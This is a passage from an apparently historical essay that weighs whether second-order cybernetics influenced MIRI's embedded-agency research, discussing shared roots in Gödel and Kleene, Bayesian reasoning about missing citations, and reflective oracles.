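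The post also includes a simulation of two teams that respond to each other after a three-week delay and overcorrect by 5%. Their swings grow to 2.7 times the original size, but settle down if both teams respond to a smoothed, shared schedule instead. This is a standard problem of feedback and delay, and the post does not discuss the observer who describes the organization. Beer was close to the second-order cyberneticians and wrote a preface for Maturana and Varela, so a reader who continued with Beer might reach them. The author had only begun to explore the field and admits to being "still an ignoramus in the cybernetics land".

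Baltieri and colleagues have the closest personal link to embedded agency, since they discussed their work with Garrabrant. They also thank Martin Biehl, who worked with Virgo on the regulator theorem for embodied agents. Baltieri, Biehl and Virgo have written together about the internal model principle, so a small group of researchers now connects embedded agency with the work that began with Ashby's theorem.

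Baltieri and colleagues also cite a 2014 paper by Egbert and Barandiaran on habits as self-sustaining patterns of movement and sensation. Such habits sound much like von Foerster's eigenbehaviour. A historian looking for an indirect route from second-order cybernetics to current work on embedded agents could begin with the 2014 paper's references.

### Common ancestors and a common problem

Both groups could have learned from the same logicians, which may explain the similarities without any contact between them. Varela recognized his truth tables in Kleene's work. Von Neumann credited Turing with the principle behind his self-reproducing machine, and von Foerster used a Turing machine to measure order. In alignment theory, Soares and Fallenstein cite Gödel's 1934 lectures, for which Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser took the notes. Soares also quotes a remark by Joel Veness and colleagues that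 AIXI combines the ideas of eight thinkers, including Turing and von Neumann.

A common background in Gödel's and Kleene's work explains the shared mathematics well, since anyone who knows that work has the tools to write a program that refers to itself and will soon encounter the liar's equation. It explains the agreement about boundaries less well, because neither Gödel nor Kleene had to decide where an organism or a robot ends.

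A common problem explains the shared concern with boundaries better than influence does. A theorist who puts the agent inside the world needs some way to determine which part of the world is the agent. People in quite different fields have found related difficulties when an observer was part of what it observed. Morgenstern found one in economic forecasting in 1928, before cybernetics existed, and Wiener found another in anthropology. If such problems arise this often, it would not be surprising if von Foerster and MIRI's researchers reached them independently.

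Meulemans and colleagues give a practical reason why the problem keeps coming up. When several agents learn at once, each has to predict others that are trying to predict it, so it needs a model of itself. Their work cites Demski and Garrabrant, so it is not an independent case. Still, an engineer who had read neither group could run into the same difficulty when training two agents to negotiate.

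### How much a missing citation proves

Demski and Garrabrant's own paper shows how an idea can influence authors who don't cite its source. In the five-and-ten problem, they use "quining" to let the agent and the universe refer to each other's code. Douglas Hofstadter named quining after the logician W. V. Quine in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and the method depends on Kleene's recursion theorem. They cite none of the three. They also use the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a program can compute, without citing Tibor Radó, who defined it. Researchers often stop citing the source of an idea once it becomes common knowledge in their field.

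Missing citations are some evidence against influence, but how much depends on the kind of influence. Suppose there is initially a 20% probability that these authors had learned directly from von Foerster. Suppose also that authors who had would cite him in 60% of their papers, and that authors who hadn't never would. One paper without a citation lowers the probability to about 9%. Three such papers would lower it to below 2% if they were independent. They aren't, because Soares worked on two of them and the third reworks the agenda, so the true figure should lie between the two.

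Authors influenced indirectly, through a family therapist or a management book, might cite von Foerster in only 5% of their papers. In that case, one missing citation lowers the probability of such influence from 20% to 19%, and three independent ones lower it to about 18%. The reference lists are therefore fairly good evidence against direct borrowing but almost no evidence against indirect influence.

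They also cover only some of the relevant papers. A citation could still turn up in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents, in *Logical Induction*, or in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. Forum posts, early drafts, reading lists and letters might contain a mention that the published work leaves out. Asking the authors what they had read before 2018 would also help. Their memories could be wrong, but a specific recollection of a book or a teacher would give a historian something to check.

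A shared mistake would be stronger evidence of influence than a shared theorem, because two people are more likely to discover the same truth independently than to make the same unusual error. Von Foerster claimed, for instance, that there are always gaps between eigenvalues, and an alignment paper that repeated this would probably have taken it from him. The theory of reflective oracles contradicts his claim. If a program tosses a fair coin and someone asks the oracle whether the chance of heads is above 50%, the oracle may answer "yes" with any probability from 0 to 1. Each probability is part of a different fixed point, and there are no gaps between these fixed points.
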